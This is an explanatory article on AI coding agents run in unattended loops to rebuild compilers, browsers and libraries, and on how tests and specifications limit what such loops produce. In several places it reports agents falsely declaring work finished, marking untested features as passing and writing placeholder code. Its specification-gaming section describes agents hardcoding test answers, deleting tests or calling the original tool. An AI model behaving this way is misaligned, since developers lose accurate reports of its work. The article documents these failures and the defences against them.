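# AI agent loops that build software from a specification, and why they copy existing products more easily than they design new ones

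## What a looped agent is and what it is asked to build

A looped coding agent is an AI system that writes software by returning repeatedly to the same goal, with no person stepping in between attempts. A controlling program starts a language model on a task and lets it edit files and run commands. Each time the model stops, the program restarts it, until a stopping condition is met. Developers began running agents this way in mid-2025, and during 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other makers of coding tools built the procedure into their products. People have used these loops to rebuild compilers, command-line tools and a language runtime (the program that executes code written in a particular language). Nearly all of these products existed in some form before the agent began.

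### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that turns the time of a comment into a phrase like "3 hours ago". The model returns a dozen lines of code without having run them. The developer pastes them into a website, tries them out and perhaps finds that a comment from an hour ago is labeled "1 hours ago".

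An agent can find that mistake without the developer, because it can run the code and see the result. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The controlling program sends the model the developer's request and descriptions of the available tools, including one that runs commands on the machine. The model then produces either a message for the developer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. So the model might write the function to a file, run it on a time one hour in the past and read "1 hours ago" in the output. It could then correct the code and run it again before writing a message to the developer that the function works. That message ends the turn and returns control to the developer.

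Bolin uses the term "harness" for the program around the model. It supplies the tools, runs them and reports test results. In a loop, it also restarts the agent.

A model can handle only a limited amount of text in a single call. This limit is the context window, which by Bolin's definition covers both input and output. Since the harness sends the history again with each call, the text grows with every command the agent runs, and a turn with hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Building a compiler will get near that limit, though writing the timestamp function never will. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a threshold. The alternative is to start a new agent with an empty window and leave it notes in a file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that compaction had not been enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5,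 which tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled. The later Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, and the engineer who ran the experiments removed the fresh starts from the harness.

A specification states what the finished product must do. For the timestamp function, it could be a sentence of prose, a list of example times with the right phrase beside each, or an existing program whose output the new one has to match. A test is a short piece of code that runs the product on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a test could give the function a time 10,800 seconds before the present and check that it returns "3 hours ago". Tests are one kind of check, which is anything used to decide whether the work meets the specification.

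Even a function this small leaves several questions open. Should a comment from 90 minutes ago say "1 hour ago" or "2 hours ago"? Should yesterday's comment say "yesterday" or "1 day ago"? What should happen when a wrongly set clock puts a comment in the future? A developer who wants the function to behave like an existing library can answer these questions by running the library. Without a library to copy, somebody has to decide the answers and write them in a form that a test can use.

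### A request, a conversation and a loop

The simplest way to use a model is the single request, where the developer asks once and accepts the result. Most work with coding agents is a conversation. *Loop engineering* (2026), Anthropic's guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of a "like" button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that seems to work, then the person reviews it and writes the next instruction. The person is both judging the result and working out what they want. For example, they may see "3 hours ago" on the page and decide that "3h" looks better.

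In an unattended loop, the developer writes the specification and the stop condition in advance and leaves, so nobody is there to have second thoughts while the agent works. The developer's preferences count only if they are written into the specification or the stop condition.

The word "loop" can also mean the cycle of model call and tool call inside a single turn, which Bolin calls the "agent loop". *Designing agentic loops*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), uses the word in this sense when it defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Every coding agent has a loop of this kind, including one that stops after a single turn. From here on, "loop" means the outer procedure, which starts the agent again on the same goal until a stop condition is met.

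### How the technique spread

The outer loop became widely known through Geoffrey Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, a blog post that names the technique after a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form, Huntley wrote, Ralph is one line of Bash, the command language of Unix-like systems:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line passes a file of instructions to the agent, waits for it to finish, and repeats with no stop condition. Each pass starts with an empty context window and takes on one piece of work. Huntley watched the output and rewrote the instructions when the agent kept making the same mistake. He sometimes threw away the agent's list of remaining tasks and had the agent write a new one.

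Huntley's own project was CURSED, a new programming language with a compiler and a standard library. In his post, he makes large claims for the method, including that it could replace most outsourcing at most companies for greenfield projects, which start without existing code. He also insists that a senior engineer must guide it, and tells readers to expect a project about 90 per cent done. These are one practitioner's impressions, unsupported by measurements, though the compiler did get built.

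*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) dates the post to July 2025 and gives the rest of the chronology. On 19 June, Dex, who works on tools for coding agents at HumanLayer, had seen Huntley demonstrate the loop at a meetup of about fifteen developers. In August Dex and a co-author published an account of a loop that produced six code repositories overnight. Huntley launched CURSED in September, after the agent had written it first in C, then in Rust and finally in Zig. In December Anthropic released an official plugin, and the technique went viral in the last weeks of the year.

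Dex did not like the plugin. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, it catches the agent when it tries to end its session and gives it the same instructions again, with the changed files still in place. Dex thinks the original worked because it split the job into small pieces and gave each its own context window, which the plugin does not do. Anthropic's page nevertheless lists 196,527 installs. By May 2026 the phrase had become a joke about office life. Willison (2026) quoted a comedian who advised employees fearing a layoff to tell the chief executive about "Ralph Loops" and ask for $18,000 of computing credits.

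By then the laboratories had begun to build loops into the agents themselves. OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex at the end of April 2026. Willison (2026) called it "their own version of the Ralph loop" in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. Anthropic added a /goal command to Claude Code in the week of 11 May, according to its *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). OpenAI took the Codex version out of its experimental stage on 21 May, the Japanese technology publisher gihyo.jp (2026) reported. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, followed on 19 August with its own /goal command, which pursues an objective until it is complete.

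### How the built-in commands decide to stop

A loop that runs unattended for hours needs a way to determine when it has finished, and tools differ considerably in how they do this. Anthropic's Ralph plugin stops when the working agent prints a phrase the user chose beforehand, such as "DONE", or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. Codex also lets the agent that did the work decide whether it is finished. In OpenAI's *Prompting* guide, the text of the goal is both the opening instruction and the criterion Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. A run can last many hours, and OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users to treat it as a background task that needs no monitoring. If Codex never decides that the task is complete, the run ends when it has used up its token budget. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, works similarly but with a tighter limit. Its */goal, Queue Steering,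 and enriched /rewind* release notes describe cycles of implementation and self-check, five by default.

In the March 2026 experiments, Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst for matters of taste such as visual design, but agents also judged their work poorly on tasks with a verifiable outcome. Using a separate agent as the evaluator helped, but early versions would still identify a real fault, reason that it was minor and approve the work. The evaluator's grades looked reasonable only after several rounds of rewriting its instructions.

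Claude Code's /goal uses such a separate judge. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn. That model returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met", or "impossible". If the verdict is "not yet met", it also gives a reason, which the working agent uses as guidance for its next turn. The loop also halts if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, since it is then only exchanging messages with the judge.

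The judge cannot run commands or open files. If a user sets the goal that every test of the timestamp function passes, the working agent has to run the tests so that the results appear in the conversation, where the judge can read them. A limit such as "stop after 20 turns" is also part of the condition, and the judge decides whether it has been reached from the agent's reports of its progress. The judge is therefore independent only in forming its own opinion, because the working agent supplies the evidence.

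Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes a stricter arrangement for its agent, Hermes. The /goal command, which the company credits to Codex and the Ralph loop, uses a judge model that reads the end of the agent's latest response, and it has a default budget of 20 turns. If the judge breaks down, the loop continues until the budget runs out. Users can add a "quality gate", a command that must succeed before the judge runs. When the gate fails, the harness passes the error output to the agent as its next instruction, and after three failed retries the goal pauses and waits for a person. Claude Code users can get a similar effect with a script that runs whenever the agent tries to stop. Unlike a judge model, such a command doesn't need tuning to make it less lenient, but somebody has to be able to write it. Writing one for the timestamp function takes a minute, but it is hard to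 see what command could test whether a page looks inviting.

Some tools emphasize the limit on how many times the agent may continue. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, for example, has an "autopilot" mode in which users can set this limit to cap the cost of a run that makes no progress.

### What people point loops at

Most of the examples OpenAI and Anthropic give are tasks with a known end state. OpenAI suggests moving a codebase from one language to another, or a whole project to a new platform while "all screens stay exactly the same visually". Anthropic suggests moving a module to a new interface until every test passes. In its guide, it recommends /goal to people who know what the finished result should be, and an ordinary conversation to people who are still exploring or deciding. Willison made nearly the same distinction in 2025, when he wrote that loops suit problems with clear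 success criteria and a lot of tedious trial and error, and that a good test suite makes loops much more useful.

In August 2025, Dex wanted a personal task manager built around AI and wrote half a page about it. One loop turned the half-page into specifications, and a second loop turned the specifications into a program. Dex read neither the specifications nor the code. The result was poor, and the specifications turned out to be far from what Dex had wanted. Dex concluded that anyone who does not know the desired end state, or how to test for it, probably does not want a loop. This was a single weekend project with 2025 models, so it is weak evidence, but the fault Dex identified was in the specifications rather than in the agent's programming ability.

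Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI lists games and prototypes among the good uses of /goal, but a user who follows its advice will first describe precisely what to build, and may add reference screens. Huntley recommends the loop for greenfield projects and would not use it on an existing codebase. A greenfield project starts with an empty folder, but it can still be a copy of a familiar program. Huntley offers CURSED, a new language, as proof that an agent can build and use something absent from its training data, but a compiler with a parser and a standard library is one of the best-understood kinds of program. At the June 2025 meetup, the discussion after Huntley's demonstration turned to how easily one could now copy 80 or 90 per cent of an existing online product.

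Looped agents get far when the target already exists, but it is unclear why. The agents may be better at reproducing designs than at coming up with them, in which case a better check would reveal the weakness but not fix it. The limit may instead lie in the checks, because a copy's output can be compared with the original's, while a new program has no such reference. If so, the same agents should do much better wherever somebody finds another way to measure success. Or the pattern may mostly reflect what people ask for, since a developer who wants to demonstrate a loop overnight has good reason to pick a target that everyone recognises.

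## How the loop runs, step by step

Huntley's line of Bash leaves nearly everything to the instruction file, which sets the order of the work, gives the rule for keeping a change, and points to the other files the agent needs. He published the instructions he used for CURSED, so readers can follow a single pass from start to finish.

### One pass of Huntley's loop

Each pass begins with an empty context window. The agent reads the specifications, a folder with one file per topic that stays the same from pass to pass, and the current version of fix_plan.md, which lists the unfinished work in order of priority. Another file, AGENT.md, explains how to build and run the compiler. Huntley produced the specifications by discussing his requirements with a model at length and then telling it to write them down.

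The agent then chooses the most important item on the plan, a decision Huntley considers models surprisingly good at. Suppose the agent chooses a missing function for sorting lists. Before writing anything, it searches the code in case an earlier agent has already added one. It gives the search to subagents, which are extra agents that have their own context windows and send back only a summary. The prompt allows up to 500 subagents for searching and for writing files, but only one for building and testing, because hundreds of simultaneous builds give poor feedback.

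Next the agent writes the sorting function and runs the tests that cover it. The prompt also requires it to fix any other failing tests. Huntley calls this stage "backpressure", and anything that rejects bad code can provide it, including a security scanner or a compiler with strict types. The check also has to be fast, since a slow one means fewer attempts per night. Huntley accepted Rust's slow compilation because he wanted its strictness for writing a compiler.

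When the tests pass, the agent updates the plan and commits the change, saving a snapshot of the code in Git, the standard version-control system. Then it exits, its context disappears, and Bash starts the next agent.

The next agent knows only what it can read in the files, which is why much of Huntley's prompt concerns note-taking. An agent that notices an unrelated bug must fix it or add it to the plan. If it needed several attempts to find the right build command, it records the command in AGENT.md. It also has to write down why each new test exists, so that a later agent that finds the test failing can decide whether to repair the code, change the test or delete it.

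Huntley limits each pass to one item because the context window is limited. He assumes about 170,000 tokens are usable, and finds that results get worse as the window fills. With Claude 3.7, which had an advertised window of 200,000 tokens, he saw quality drop at around 150,000. Each pass reloads the specifications, which he admits is wasteful, but a small task leaves room for them and for the test output. He doesn't always keep to one item, though. The prompt he published asks for the ten most important items, and he advises going back to one when the agent starts to go wrong.

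### The loop as an algorithm

Without the details of CURSED, the procedure looks like this:

```
state = starting code, plan and notes
repeat
    candidate = agent(specification, state)
    if check(candidate) passes
        state = candidate
    else
        discard the candidate, or send it back for repair
until the stop condition holds
```

The agent step is partly random, so the same specification and state can produce a good candidate on one pass and a bad one on the next. The state holds all of the loop's memory. Only the check connects the state to the specification, so anything the check doesn't cover can drift from the specification. Dex recalls Huntley describing "overbaking", in which a loop left running too long adds things nobody requested, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. A test suite for a programming language would not normally reject an extra cryptography module.

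In Huntley's version, the rule for accepting or rejecting a candidate is only a sentence in the prompt, which tells the agent to commit when the tests pass. Nothing in the Bash line prevents the agent from committing when they fail. The loop runs until Huntley stops it.

### A toy example

How much does it matter whether the harness enforces that line? An illustration with invented numbers gives some idea. A product has 1,000 tests, and at the start it passes none of them. Each pass of the loop repairs 5 failing tests and breaks 1% of the tests that currently pass. If P is the number passing now, the number after the next pass is

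P + 5 − 0.01 × P

With 100 tests passing, the agent gains 5 and loses 1 on each pass. With 400 passing, it gains 5 and loses 4, and at 500 the gains and losses cancel. Starting from zero, the total after n passes is 500 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which comes to 317 after 100 passes, 475 after 300 and 497 after 500. Progress slows because there is more working code for the agent to damage, even though the agent is as capable as before.

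The ceiling equals the number of repairs per pass divided by the breakage rate, here 5 / 0.01 = 500. More passes bring the product closer to the ceiling but don't raise it. Halving the breakage rate to 0.5% or doubling the repairs to 10 per pass would raise the ceiling to 1,000.

Now suppose the harness discards any commit that breaks a passing test, and treat the 1% as each test's independent chance of breaking. The number of passing tests can no longer fall, so the ceiling at 500 disappears. However, clean passes become rare as the product grows:

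| Tests passing | Tests broken in an average pass | Chance that a pass breaks none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 900 | 9 | 0.01% |

On average, this strict loop needs about 2,900 passes to reach 500 passing tests and about 165,000 to reach 900. A more lenient rule, which keeps any commit that raises the total number of passing tests, reaches 900 in roughly 2,000 passes. However, it may keep commits that break features that already worked.

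Real agents do better than the strict loop because they can see which test they broke and fix the code before committing, whereas the toy agent throws the whole attempt away. Huntley includes an instruction to do this in his prompt. In the example, this amounts to a lower breakage rate.

### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's engineers built a harness with the same basic shape, described in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025). Their test request was to build a clone of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, fell short in two ways. Early on, it tried to build the whole site at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to infer what had been done. Later, a new session would find much of the site already built and declare the job finished.

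The harness therefore gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. The agent in this session, called the "initializer", writes a script that starts the website, a progress file, a first Git commit and a list of more than 200 features. One feature, for example, is that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation, and the list gives the steps for testing it. The initializer marks every feature as failing. Each later session works on a small piece and leaves the code in a state that another developer could pick up.

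*How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, ZhiKe AI's summary of the post, describes each session's routine. The agent reads the progress file and the Git log, starts the site, and confirms in a browser that basic chat still works before taking the highest-priority unfinished feature. It may change only the field in the feature list that records whether a feature passes, and it is told in the prompt that deleting or editing tests is unacceptable. Without explicit instructions to test in a browser, Claude sometimes sent the server a request from the command line and marked the feature as passing, although it failed for anyone using the page. Browser testing caught many such faults, but Claude couldn't see the browser's native pop-up alerts and missed some bugs there.

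The biggest difference from Huntley's loop is that Anthropic's feature list is permanent, while Huntley's plan is disposable. The list therefore also provides a stop condition, because the site is finished when every feature passes. Working through the list is slow. A package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, follows the same two-agent pattern, and according to its description, a coding session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours.

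A model wrote 200 testable requirements from the five words "build a clone of claude.ai", presumably because its training had covered what a chat website does. The page for a talk at AI Engineer's 2026 European conference lists similar requests for this harness: a browser, a clone of Slack and a clone of Salesforce. Each request relies on many design decisions that other people have already made. If the request were for something unfamiliar, the initializer would have to make those decisions itself, and every later session would treat them as settled.

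Anthropic soon removed parts of the design. Its *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a successor with separate agents for planning, building and evaluation. At first the builder still took one feature at a time. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped that rule, and the builder worked coherently for over two hours without it. According to the post, every component of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and such assumptions go out of date. Huntley's one-item rule is probably an example, since he based it on mid-2025 models.

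Few people have measured how much the harness contributes. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audited 246 repositories and found little beyond one comparison, in which the same model completed between 17 and 22 of 25 tasks (68% to 88%) depending on which of eight harnesses it ran in. This suggests that the harness matters, but with so few tasks, some of the gap could be luck.

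### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

Huntley advises against coordinating many agents. He argues that each one is unpredictable and that a network of them would be a mess, so his loop has one main agent working in one repository. Cursor tried the opposite. Its engineer Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked together for close to a week on a web browser called FastRender and had written over a million lines of code.

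The project had begun with a single agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later and longer account, Lin describes asking Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The agent lost track of the work and kept announcing success. Lin next gave a group of equal agents a shared file where each could claim a task, with a lock that let only one write at a time. Agents failed to release the lock, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided the hard problems and made small, safe changes, because no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole.

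Dividing the roles solved most of this. In the design Lin described in January, planners explore the code and create tasks, and workers complete the tasks without any view of the larger project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Fortune (2026) likened the arrangement to a software team. In the longer account, though, the judge belongs to an intermediate version, which was too rigid because every cycle had to wait for its slowest worker. Lin then merged planning and supervision into one continuously running agent and dropped the judge. That agent had too many duties, and it slept at random, stopped handing out work and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

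The final version has a main planner that writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker has its own copy of the code and, when it finishes, sends the planner a report of its results, concerns and surprises. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once, some 300 to a machine, and that nobody could steer them once they had started, except by stopping the run.

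Lin also had the toy example's problem with strict checks, but for a different reason. When the harness required every commit to be correct, one typo could hold up the whole system. Dozens of agents would leave their own tasks to fix the same mistake and get in each other's way. So Lin let small errors through. By his account, other agents fixed them within a few commits, and the error rate stayed low and steady. He recommends that an agent regularly take a snapshot and clean it up before release.

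### Whether the browser worked

The announcement came with a video and a link to the code, but no instructions for building it. Two days later, on 16 January, embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the compiler had stopped with 34 errors. They couldn't find a commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. They conceded that Cursor had never said the browser worked, but said the announcement gave that impression. In the Hacker News discussion that embedding-shape started, commenters relayed a report that an outsider had got the browser running after two hours of fixing errors, and had found that some pages took a minute to load.

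Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January and got a working browser, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign beside one of them. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared several times. He was impressed, and took the obvious faults as evidence that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine. A few days later, Lin showed him the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still writing support for it.

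In a thread that lumpa started, Willison wrote that the agents had compiled the browser constantly as they worked, fixing errors as they arose, and that only the public automated builds had failed. Lin's tolerance for small errors explains much of the disagreement. Each worker could compile its own copy while the shared version nearly always contained a mistake somewhere, which would make a run of 100 broken commits unsurprising. This explanation is harder to reconcile with Willison's further claim that the project could build the whole time. As the critics said, the version Cursor first published didn't compile, but a working browser did exist.

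The claim that the agents built the browser "from scratch" also needs qualifying. They used existing libraries for drawing and for shaping text, which is common practice. But they also used a library called Taffy for part of the page layout, which is the browser engine's own job. Lin hadn't intended that, and told Willison that his instructions had never specified how much the agents should write themselves. The agents had the official web standards in the repository and sample images to compare their pages with. Lin had chosen a browser partly because browsers are well specified.

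FastRender's code is hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives it 2.1 stars out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability, which is in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-kept codebase. It sells the tool that produced these scores and has an interest in alarming results, but it scored FastRender with the same model it uses for other systems.

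Code size is a poor measure of how much the agents achieved. Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes was so annoyed by the publicity around FastRender that they built their own browser. In three days, with a single Codex agent, they produced 20,000 lines of Rust that displayed ordinary web pages without any outside Rust libraries. Willison put FastRender at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The comparison is rough because the two browsers have different features. More importantly, a person directed the single agent throughout, while Lin's agents ran on their own.

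### Do more loops repair what loops break?

Huntley admits that his method has faults. Agents wrote placeholder code that compiled but did nothing useful. When they searched for an existing function and failed to find it, they wrote it again. Some mornings he woke to a codebase that didn't compile. His specification also defined one keyword for two conflicting purposes, which he didn't notice for a month. He says different prompts and more loops will fix whatever the agents got wrong.

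The claim is strongest where a check can locate the fault. A compiler reports the file and line of each error, and an agent can work through the list. When one list was too long for Claude's context window, Huntley had Google's Gemini write a repair plan from it. The best evidence for the claim comes from Cursor. According to Lin, agents in a later run split FastRender into many separate packages, which left the code badly broken, but they brought it back towards a working state within a few days.

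Starting again can also take less work than repairing the old result. Dex ran a loop for six hours to bring a messy website into line with written coding standards. The team liked the result, but nobody merged it because by then it conflicted with other people's changes. Dex concluded that it made sense to run the same loop again on the newer code. This works because the standards document, which took about an hour of human effort, still applies.

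Placeholders are harder to get rid of. Huntley says models produce them because training rewards code that compiles, and a placeholder compiles. His prompt forbids them in capital letters, but he warns that agents may ignore this at first. When they do, he runs more loops to find the placeholders and add them to the plan. Lin found that a prohibition such as "no partial implementations" worked better than a reminder to finish, but neither Lin nor Huntley gives figures.

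Anthropic's March 2026 post gives a more detailed record. Agents built a music production program, and a separate evaluator operated it like a user. The evaluator's first report listed several features that appeared in the interface but didn't work, including clips that a user couldn't drag along the timeline. In its second report, the evaluator still found a record button that switched on and off without recording any sound. Repeated rounds helped, but only because the evaluator tried to use the features. A test that checked only whether the button changed state would have passed on every round.

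More passes could not have fixed the doubled keyword, because every agent loaded the same contradictory specification, and code that satisfied one definition violated the other. In his printed prompt, Huntley now tells agents to correct any inconsistencies they find in the specifications. This may catch some contradictions, but an agent can remove one by deleting either side, and only Huntley knows which side he meant. Lin similarly blamed his own initial specification when the architecture of his first simple browser could not grow into a full one.

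In the toy example, more loops alone leave the product stuck at 500 tests, but better prompts can raise that limit. The part of Huntley's reply about prompts is therefore stronger than the part about loops. It is also very hard to refute, because when a prompt fails, one can always suppose that a better one exists, and Huntley describes no case that would count against him. Somebody still has to notice the fault and write the better prompt, as Huntley did for CURSED.

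## What the agent's work is checked against

A loop stops once its check accepts the program, so if the check would accept both a good program and a bad one, the developer may get either. A check that accepts fewer different programs determines more about what the developer gets.

### Four kinds of check

A prose specification leaves the most to judgment. Suppose the specification for the timestamp function is "show the age of a comment in friendly words". The phrases "3 hours ago", "3h" and "this morning" all fit, so a person or a judge model has to decide whether each is acceptable.

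A computer can check the agent's output against a worked example without relying on anyone's opinion. In the earlier test, 10,800 seconds must give "3 hours ago", so "3h" fails. But the example covers only that input and doesn't specify what the function should print for 12,600 seconds, or three and a half hours.

A conformance suite contains many such examples. Willison's *12 posts tagged "conformance-suites"* defines it as tests designed to run against different implementations of the same protocol or standard. The suite must therefore work with any programming language. A good suite also grows as people add tests for the cases that earlier implementations got wrong.

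A reference program is an existing program whose behavior counts as correct. It can cover more cases than any list of examples because it produces an output for any input, including inputs nobody thought to write a test for. For example, a harness could give the timestamp function and an existing library the same million random times and compare the phrases they return. MirrorCode and ProgramBench, two benchmarks of how well agents rebuild software, use existing programs as their targets. But a reference program's unintended behavior also counts as correct, so if the library prints "1 hours ago", the timestamp function has to print it too.

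This ranking has exceptions. A suite of ten thousand tests checks more of the agent's work than a harness that queries a reference program ten times. Some tasks also need no right answers, because a score such as running speed can rank any candidate.

### A library with no code

In January 2026 Drew Breunig released whenwords, a library that does the timestamp function's job and a few related ones. Unlike most libraries, it contains no code. *All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026) describes it as a specification of about 500 lines, a data file of 125 tests, and a short prompt to paste into a coding agent along with the name of a programming language. The agent writes five functions and reruns the tests until they all pass. One function, timeago, produces phrases like "3 hours ago". The installation page, *Building whenwords*, lists 36 tests for timeago and 89 for the other four functions.

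Breunig tried Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and Claude produced a working version in each on the first attempt. The versions are equally good by the only check available, but they may still behave differently.

The Ruby Toolbox's *whenwords* page lists the thresholds in one Ruby version. A comment less than 45 seconds old is "just now", one of 45 to 89 seconds is "1 minute ago", and from 90 seconds to 44 minutes the phrase gives the number of minutes. At 90 seconds, or 1.5 minutes, the Ruby version prints "2 minutes ago", so it rounds. Programmers have two common rules for rounding an exact half. Ruby's built-in rounding rounds half up by default, turning 1.5 into 2 and 2.5 into 3. Python's rounds half to the nearest even number, turning both into 2. Two agents could therefore easily end up with different rules without either making a decision.

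This hypothetical example uses two versions of timeago that differ only in this way and a test file with four cases.

| Age of comment | Expected phrase | Half up | Half to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | just now | just now | just now |
| 60 seconds | 1 minute ago | 1 minute ago | 1 minute ago |
| 90 seconds | 2 minutes ago | 2 minutes ago | 2 minutes ago |
| 300 seconds | 5 minutes ago | 5 minutes ago | 5 minutes ago |
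| 150 seconds | (no test) | 3 minutes ago | 2 minutes ago |

Both versions pass all four tests, but they give different results for a comment that is 150 seconds old. They differ on 21 of the 2,551 whole-second ages between 90 seconds and 44 minutes. If somebody added 36 more tests at random ages in that range, there would be about a 74% chance that all of them missed the difference. A tester who had thought about rounding would need only one test to find it. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to how much of the program's behavior a suite determines.

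The real whenwords also had a rounding problem. Breunig (2026), in *The Rise of Spec Driven Development*, reports that a user, Mathias Lafeldt, found several situations where the specification required rounding up but three tests required rounding down, so no program could satisfy both. Since the prompt requires every test to pass, an agent that follows it will follow the tests, whichever rule the author preferred.

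Breunig first thought of the process as an equation, in which a specification and tests go in and code comes out. Two months after the release, in a talk titled *The Spec Driven Development Triangle*, Breunig (2026) called this a mistake, because writing the code exposes decisions that neither the specification nor the tests contain. By then he put the number of whenwords tests at about 750. In discussions of larger projects of this kind, he had read threads of twenty comments about the right way to implement something, even where the goal was to run Python perfectly and the tests already existed.

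### Why tests never settle everything

More tests would have caught the rounding difference, but no finite number of tests can rule out every difference. Any program that passes would still pass if its answer were changed for an input that no test covers.

Even for a tiny problem, an enormous number of programs pass the tests. A function that takes a 32-bit number and answers yes or no has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible inputs, so there are 2 to the power of 4,294,967,296 possible functions. Each test of a new input halves the number that pass, so 125 tests reduce the exponent only to 4,294,967,171.

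Tests are still useful because agents don't choose among these functions at random. Nearly all of the functions are patternless lists of answers that nobody would write. An agent writes fairly short, general code, guided by the specification and by similar code in its training data, so the tests only have to distinguish between a few plausible versions. Tests therefore help more with a familiar kind of product, where the agent's first guess is already close.

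An agent can also write a lookup table, a program that stores the test inputs next to the expected outputs. The agent reads the whenwords tests from a file, so it could write a version of the library that stores all 125 answers. That version would pass the tests but fail when given a different time.

To detect this, a developer could give the agent 100 of the 125 tests and hold out the other 25. A lookup table built from the 100 would fail the held-out tests, while a general solution should pass nearly all of them. But if none of the held-out tests covers 150 seconds, they will miss the rounding difference. They also become less reliable with reuse, because a developer who runs the loop fifty times and keeps the version with the best held-out result has started to select for those particular tests. And if the suite is public, the model may have seen it in training, even if the developer removes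 the file from the folder. A harness with a reference program can avoid many of these problems by generating new inputs for every comparison.

### Specification gaming

The lookup table is an example of specification gaming, which means passing a check without doing what its author wanted. The definition leaves out the agent's motives, which are hard to establish, so taken literally it also covers an accidental rounding bug that no test catches. People usually reserve the term for solutions that pass only because the check is weak. One way to tell the difference is to add the missing test and see how much of the solution has to change. The rounding bug takes a line to fix, but with the lookup table the agent has to start again.

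Agents can game a specification in other ways. An agent can edit or delete a failing test, which is why Anthropic's harness prompt forbids it. It can also write a function that returns a plausible value without computing it. If the task is to rebuild an existing tool and the tool is still on the machine, the agent can call it and return its output. A developer can lock the test files and remove the original tool, but these precautions only block methods that someone has thought of.

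### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to have Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the project. The compiler was to be written from scratch in Rust, with no dependencies. It was meant to be compatible with GCC, the free compiler from the 1980s that is usually used to build Linux, and to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini specified a few parts of the design, left the rest to Claude, and put a great deal of work into checking the result.

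He ran 16 agents at once, each in a Bash loop much like Huntley's. The loops had no stop condition. He prompted each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the result was perfect. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code.

An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronization forced the later one to pick something else. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent its own changes to the shared repository and deleted the text file. Lin's agents at Cursor had struggled with a single lock that guarded the whole task list, whereas a forgotten lock in this system would hold up only one task. No agent was in charge, and each generally took what Carlini calls the "next most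 obvious" problem. He gave a few of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster or criticizing its design as an expert Rust programmer would.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback from them. He writes that the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. Because the agents had limited context windows, the test harness printed only a few lines and sent the details to a log file. The log put each error and its cause on a single line so that an agent could search for it.

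Agents also did not keep track of time and would spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so that it could detect when it had broken something, but different agents had different samples. Together, 16 independent 10% samples cover about 81% of the tests.

While many separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each taking a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile. They got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel. The kernel is one huge program, so they had only one failing result to work from. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

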